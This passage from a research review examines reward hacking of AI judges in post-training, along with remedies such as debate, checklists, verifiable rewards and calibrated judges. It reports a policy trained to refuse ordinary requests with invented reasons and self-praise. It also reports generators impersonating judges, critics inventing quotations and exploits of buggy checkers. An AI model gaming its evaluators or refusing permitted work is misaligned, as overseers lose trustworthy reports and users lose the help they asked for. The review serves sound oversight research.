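*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Yale, tests whether a judge that reasons before scoring holds up better on open-ended requests. The gold judge was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores. Some gave only a score, while others also learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues then trained three policies against each kind of judge for up to 1,200 steps.

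Most policies trained with judges that gave only a score eventually earned the maximum reward, but their gold scores rose and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Policies trained with reasoning judges looked much better, and their gold scores kept rising, with a sharp increase after 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers then read the answers and found that, after 1,100 steps, a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B was refusing ordinary requests, inventing reasons why it had to refuse, and praising its own refusals. All 100 examples they inspected followed this pattern. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target this behavior, but the judge still failed to detect it. So in this experiment, a rising gold score didn't mean the answers had improved.

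The same answers fooled GPT-4.1, a judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. It compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them separately, and it used different requests and instructions. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 scored the Llama policy at 89.6 percent, above Google's Gemini 2.5 (85.2) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4). The policy scored lower on difficult prompts (39.1 percent), but another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers, scored 86.2 percent. The two policies based on Qwen models did worse on this benchmark.

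The reasoning judges were not much closer to the gold judge on ordinary answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the best of them scored 89.3, while a larger judge that gave only scores reached 89.7 when given written criteria. Policies trained with that larger judge learned to exploit it but did not fool the gold judge. The same happened with reasoning judges that were not trained on the gold judge's reasoning. This suggests that a judge trained on another judge's reasoning also picks up that judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the trained judge can also fool the one it learned from.

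### When the checklist is the problem

For questions without a single correct answer, developers often give the judge a list of specific criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way on medical and scientific questions. Either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b decided which criteria each answer met, and three leading models later checked those decisions. The three models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders typically agree with each other. On the medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weaker judge but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger one.

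This is the best result for a stronger judge, and it involves the same model that Liu and colleagues' policies learned to fool. Specific criteria may be harder to exploit than an overall score. The training may also have been too short, since the policies in the other experiment took at least 700 steps before their gold scores rose sharply.

But the stronger judge did not guarantee better answers. The three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of the medical prompts when they used the checklist to compare them, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 percent when they compared without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but also much wordier, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the checklists' weight rewarded including something and only 9 percent went to avoiding errors or unwanted content, so even a judge that applies such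 a list perfectly will reward added material and largely ignore mistakes.

### Repairing a judge's instructions

Optimization can exploit a judge even when no model's weights change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes commercial systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions, a judge scores the results, and the system keeps the higher-scoring version. In one case, the judge compared an agent's explanations for its findings with those of human contract reviewers. The share it accepted rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent identified problems no more precisely than before. The rewritten instructions had made it fill its explanations with vocabulary that the judge scored highly.

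Wahi records attempts to repair a different judge, which rated the code quality of 54 software directories from 1 to 5. The table shows how often its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings and how far off they were on average.

| Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| Score limits for one kind of memory leak | 46.3% | 0.69 |
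| Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| Score limits for another kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| Reasons first, then the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that constraining a judge's output works better than telling it what to value. The table supports this only weakly. The four unsuccessful changes differ from the original by at most two directories, and the successful one gained only three. People rated just 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match their ratings rated the rest. The rewording clearly produced no large improvement, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

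In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced the judge's scoring criteria with a placeholder. The software could then no longer read the judge's output, so it recorded a default rating of 3 for everything. These default ratings happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores were, so the system selected the broken instructions as an improvement. A stronger judge would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the software around it.

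Some repairs work. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent in training learned to exploit the language model judge inside the benchmark's checker. The researchers added one general style check, and the hacking stopped in follow-up experiments. But when Lyu and colleagues blocked the kind of answer that a policy had exploited first and repeated the training, the policy exploited another kind only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

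### From model judges to people

Kenton and colleagues expect a similar problem with human judges once AI systems become slightly more capable than people, because people may then be unable to evaluate the answers accurately. The problem requires only that a judge makes consistent mistakes and that the policy can produce answers that trigger them. Human raters' mistakes are somewhat consistent, since many raters give too much credit for the same things, such as length.

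The speed of hacking in these experiments probably doesn't carry over to human judges. Each of Wang's judges gave 9,600 verdicts over 150 steps without changing, whereas people get tired, disagree with one another and may become suspicious when they keep seeing the same trick. These differences protect people less in RLHF, where the policy trains against a fixed reward model. The policy can then mislead people if the wrong answers that fool the reward model also fool them, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

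The answers that fool people will often differ from those that fool model judges. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, two strong judges missed the problem with the refusals, but the researchers who read them noticed it, as would a user who asked for an essay and got a refusal. Experts also did better than Wahi's code judge on some serious defects. For robustness, the judge gave 4 out of 5 to a program that would run out of memory under heavy use, while an expert gave it 1. A hurried rater is more likely to accept a fluent solution with one wrong sum than failures like these. Researchers could test whether answers that fool model judges also fool people by showing people a mix of wrong answers that fooled several judges and wrong answers from before training, then comparing how often they accept each kind.

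## Can better-informed judges restore the link?

A hurried rater who accepts a fluent solution with one wrong sum would probably reject it if something drew attention to that sum. Several proposals for better judging try to point out such errors. In the lens model, they raise environmental predictability, Re, by giving the judge valid cues that were missing or too slow to use. Other proposals improve how the judge weights the cues, which raises the matching index, G. Some don't change the verdict but try to infer what the judge believed when giving it. A remedy that works on a fixed set of answers may still fail once a policy trains on the verdicts, and few experiments have tested this.

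### Passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of help for people who check AI answers against a source. A language model had extracted five facts from each of three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced about 30 percent of these answers with plausible wrong ones. Each of 162 participants judged 15 answers using the whole article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, or a language model's explanation of the answer.

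| Help | Time per correct verdict | Correct verdicts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

The last two columns are calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong. They show a problem hidden by overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the groups because people who accept nearly everything do well when most answers are right. If half the answers had been wrong and participants had judged them the same way, they would have been correct 82 percent of the time with the article or the paragraphs and 69 percent of the time with the explanations. All three groups were equally confident.

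For training, the important figure is the gap between how often judges accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. It was about 65 percentage points with either the article or the paragraphs, and 39 with the explanations. Judges given the paragraphs therefore provided about as strong a signal as judges given the article, in almost 30 percent less time. The paragraphs worked less well for lists and summaries, whose evidence is spread across an article, although that difference could be due to chance.

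The result for explanations may depend on how they were produced. The researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check each answer. Explanations from a model that was actually checking for errors might have helped more.

Irons and colleagues tested only fixed answers. Their search used the answer's words to find paragraphs, so a policy in training might learn to word a wrong answer so that the search returns paragraphs that seem to support it. Searching with the question alone would be harder to exploit. The reward model would also need to see the paragraphs, as it needed to see the full story in the corrected version of the reading experiment.

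### Debate with verified quotations

Another way to bring out evidence is to have a second model argue against the first. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this on reading questions from QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues also used. Two models that could read the story argued for different answers over three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. The judge saw the question and the arguments, but not the story. Software marked quotations as verified if they matched the text.

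For comparison, the researchers used a setup they call consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions. Consultancy is closer to ordinary approval training, where the judge hears only the policy's case for its own answer.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

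In an earlier study, people who could read the stories answered about 89 percent of such difficult questions correctly, so debate recovered most of the accuracy the judges lost by not having the text.

Khan and colleagues also applied some optimization pressure by having a model without access to the story choose the most persuasive of several versions of each argument. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more when they defended the right answer. In consultancy, persuasiveness increased more for wrong answers, and judges became less accurate. The pressure was mild, though. Choosing from 16 versions, as in the main comparison, corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 1.8 per argument, and the researchers did not train a policy.

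The researchers limit their conclusion to debates with verifiable evidence. They point out that without it, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. Verified quotations can also mislead. Wen and colleagues' model, for example, chose real fragments to support wrong options. In a debate, however, the opponent can quote the lines that the first debater left out.

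### Debate without verified evidence

More recent experiments without verified quotations have given weaker results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before reading a debate to 57.6 percent afterwards. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

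The improvement was large partly because the debate group happened to start below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so its accuracy might have risen somewhat anyway. The two groups had only about 90 and 80 members, and chance could explain the nine-point difference between their final scores. When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered that of the small model Gemma 3 4B from 72 to 48 percent.

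A debate can also reward rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models argue over who committed the crime in detective stories with known solutions. They then kept to the facts of the story but rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length or logical fallacies, or to make its early claims frame what followed. Among 369 participants, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right.

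The researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one language model, so the effect of ordinary rhetoric is probably smaller. But training would select for persuasive rhetoric in a similar way. If both debaters learned the same techniques, the effects might cancel out, but the experiment always gave them to only one side.

Debate is meant for questions the judge can't answer alone, and truth may have little natural advantage on those questions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that, in conversations with language models, arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their initial answer. Arguments for false claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. An opponent who exposes flaws could give truth an advantage, but only if the judge can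 recognize those flaws.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a version of debate in which one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's objections without testing them.

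Where the critic helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points compared with consultancy. One critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. For fixed answers, the method therefore requires little more than one extra piece of writing per answer. Five pairings are too few to establish the rule firmly, but it makes sense under the lens model because a critic with no more knowledge than the judge cannot supply a new valid cue.

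### Debate under training

Kenton and colleagues tested debate in actual training, on the mathematics problems where their policy had learned to exploit a weaker judge. They trained one model both to write solutions, as the generator, and to argue against them, as the critic. The critic's reward was one minus the generator's. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, which closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training with an answer key.

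The critic's effect after the peak matters more. Accuracy stayed close to its best level as training continued instead of declining, so developers would not have to find the right moment to stop. The critic also prevented some crude manipulation. Without it, the generator learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90 percent of its answers contained them by the time training was 30 percent complete.

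The critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Software that compared the quotations with the solution would catch this particular trick.

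A separate test suggests that the judge limits what debate can achieve. When Kenton and colleagues gave the critic the correct verdicts to learn from, the critic learned to classify solutions accurately but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth.

Debate training also takes a lot of compute. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems. They have not tested debate training on subjects without checkable answers, where a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible one.

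### Rewards that a program can check

Verifiable rewards replace the persuadable judge with a program that can compare an answer with a reference, run code against tests or, as a proof checker, confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A confident tone alone then adds no reward, and right answers always receive more than wrong ones. By the covariance condition, optimization therefore makes right answers more common whenever the policy produces both right and wrong answers to a prompt.

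Training results agree with this. Like Kenton and colleagues, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used an answer key to train a model in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 new math problems rose from 72.2 to 76.9 percent in 100 steps. Random rewards raised it only to 72.8 percent, so the improvement came from the answer key and not from reinforcement learning as such.

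The guarantee covers only what the program checks, and comparing a solution with a reference answer doesn't check the method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines solutions to science problems that reach the result by a shortcut, such as closing in on a number by repeated trial when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. A shortcut matters to someone who relies on the reasoning or expects the skill to carry over to other problems, even though it doesn't make the answer less correct. When asked to find such shortcuts in the same 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26 percent, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46 percent. Checking individual steps for mistakes was also a poor way to find shortcuts, because every step of a shortcut can be correct.

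*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a program may pass the available tests but fail on inputs they omit. A proof checker leaves fewer gaps than tests do because it checks every step, but it can't check whether the formal statement expresses the theorem people had in mind. It also doesn't check the prose in which a model explains the proof.

The checking program can itself contain errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) introduced realistic bugs into programs that check math answers, code and requests to software tools. Optimization then found wrong answers that the buggy checkers accepted. The paper recommends testing a checker with many unusual inputs before training. Mistakes that give too much credit deserve the most attention. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the damage they caused grew 2.3 times as steeply with the checker's error as the damage from mistakes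 that give too little credit.

Even a perfect checker only establishes that the policy is right on the training problems. Kenton and colleagues found that the difference between reward on training problems and reward on new ones was much larger with the answer key than with the model judge, and they don't yet know why.

Running a checker usually takes little effort, and most of the work is in preparing the answers, tests or formal statements. A model also learns nothing from a checker when every attempt at a problem fails, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's model failed all eight attempts on 823 of its 5,584 training problems.

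### Rewards that state a probability

For problems without an answer key, Agnihotri and Kapoor propose a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is right, with that estimate serving as the reward. They aim for well-calibrated estimates.

The covariance condition shows why this would be valuable. Suppose the reward is calibrated on the policy's current answers to a prompt. Among answers with reward R, the share that are right is then R. The average of truth, T, therefore equals the average of R, and the average of T · R equals the average of R². It follows that

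Cov(T, R) = Var(R)

Accuracy then rises by one point for every point of reward, and optimization can't reduce it. The judge doesn't need to be very accurate. If it is often unsure, its scores vary little and training is slow, but training still increases accuracy. This holds only while the reward remains calibrated on the policy's current answers.

Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, the company that built the judge they tested. The judge has about 26 billion parameters and never receives the reference answer. They ask it whether an answer is correct, reverse the order of the options, ask again and average the two probabilities. They then adjust the result with a formula fitted to 1,024 labeled answers from four other models:

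adjusted log-odds = 1.04 · (raw log-odds) − 0.56

This turns a raw probability of 80 percent into 71 percent. The researchers kept the formula fixed during training and checked it on 25,600 of the policy's answers. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated probability and averaged the differences between stated probability and actual accuracy. The error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary language-model judge built on the same underlying model and adjusted in the same way.

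The table shows the policy's accuracy on new problems after 100 steps with each reward.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary model judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge's average score never exceeded the policy's true accuracy during training, so there was no sign of hacking. But the researchers trained only one policy with each reward, so the 1.3-point difference between the two model judges could be due to chance. They don't claim that better calibration produced a better policy.

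The adjustment can't have improved the judge's ranking, because it keeps the answers' probabilities in the same order. The judge ranked answers better than the ordinary judge because of its earlier training. When one of eight answers to a problem was right, it put that answer first 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the ordinary judge. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee good ranking, because a judge that gave every answer the policy's average accuracy on that problem would be perfectly calibrated but unable to rank the answers.

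Calibration was worse on difficult problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems it mostly failed, the judge gave the policy's answers an average 28 percent probability of being right, but 17 percent were. The policy's accuracy on new problems reached 74.1 percent, compared with 75.3 percent when trained with the answer key, a gap that could be chance. On a fixed set of programming answers, when the judge reported more than 90 percent confidence, it was right only 74 percent of the time. The judge reads code without running it, so however it weighs the visible cues, it can miss a bug that appears only on certain inputs.

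Consulting several model judges may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases where a similar kind of judge was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three strong language models was the same wrong answer. That test used fixed answers, but Zhou's policy learned during training to fool a whole panel.

The calibrated judge requires labeled examples and considerable computing power. Scoring took 146 of the 340 seconds in each training step, on a separate processor. The judge was also about 15 times as large as the policy, but the greatest concern is a policy more capable than its judge. The test also lasted only 100 steps, while some policies trained against reasoning judges took at least 700 steps to find their most successful exploit.

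### Allowing for what the evaluator believes

A mistaken verdict can be reasonable given what the evaluator believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. When the hand was only between the ball and the camera, evaluators sometimes thought it had grasped the ball and approved, so training rewarded the wrong behavior. Developers who knew what the evaluators believed could reward grasping instead.

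In the formal version, the evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. Each feature has a value to the evaluator and is present to some degree:

approval = sum of (believed degree · value)

true value = sum of (actual degree · value)

If developers know the approvals and the beliefs, they can try to solve for the values, then apply those values to what actually happened.

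The earlier example of an agent that installs software shows the difficulty. The evaluator scored an empty log at −3, believing there was a one-third chance of a hidden failure and a two-thirds chance that the agent had skipped the installation. If h and s are the values of those two outcomes, then

h/3 + 2s/3 = −3

The true values, h = −9 and s = 0, satisfy this equation, but so do h = −3 and s = −3. Suppose the evaluator reads another log, considers the two outcomes equally likely, and scores the log at −4.5. This gives a second equation, and only the true values satisfy both.

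Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across observations to cover every combination of features that can occur. If the evaluator never suspects that a quotation might be invented, we can't infer from its approvals how bad it would consider an invented quotation.

The proof assumes that developers know the evaluator's features and beliefs, as well as the actual features of each outcome. It also assumes that the evaluator can give numerical scores. The researchers show that a less exact model of the beliefs can sometimes be enough, and suggest building one from a language model's internal representations. They ran no experiments, so the resources this would require are unknown.

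The method may add little when the goal is factual accuracy. Developers already know that raters prefer real statistics to invented ones, but they usually don't know which statistics are real. If they did, they could tell the raters.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) consider what raters believe about the model's abilities. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects perfect driving prefers the short road, but a car that drives imperfectly may go off the cliff if it is trained on that preference.

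They prove a limit on the damage. If the rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained policy loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that each step gives to later rewards. If γ is 0.9, an error of 1 costs at most 10. The proof assumes that raters apply their beliefs without noise, that they compare single steps, and that the trained policy follows every preference exactly.

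Dandekar and colleagues also found that simple interventions could change people's beliefs about an agent's abilities, which in turn changed their preferences. In artificial tasks, training generally worked best when those beliefs were close to the ideal ones, and assuming a perfect agent often gave worse results. This proposal therefore has some support from training, unlike Lang and Forré's, though not from training language models.

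The same reasoning could apply to a model's answers. A rater who thinks the model knows the research literature may prefer an answer full of exact figures, but might prefer one that claims less after learning how often the model invents them. Giving raters those error rates would take few resources compared with training a critic or a larger judge, and it is the kind of task information that helped judges most in the lens model studies. Developers would have to keep measuring the rates on the model's new answers, because training can change how often its figures are wrong.
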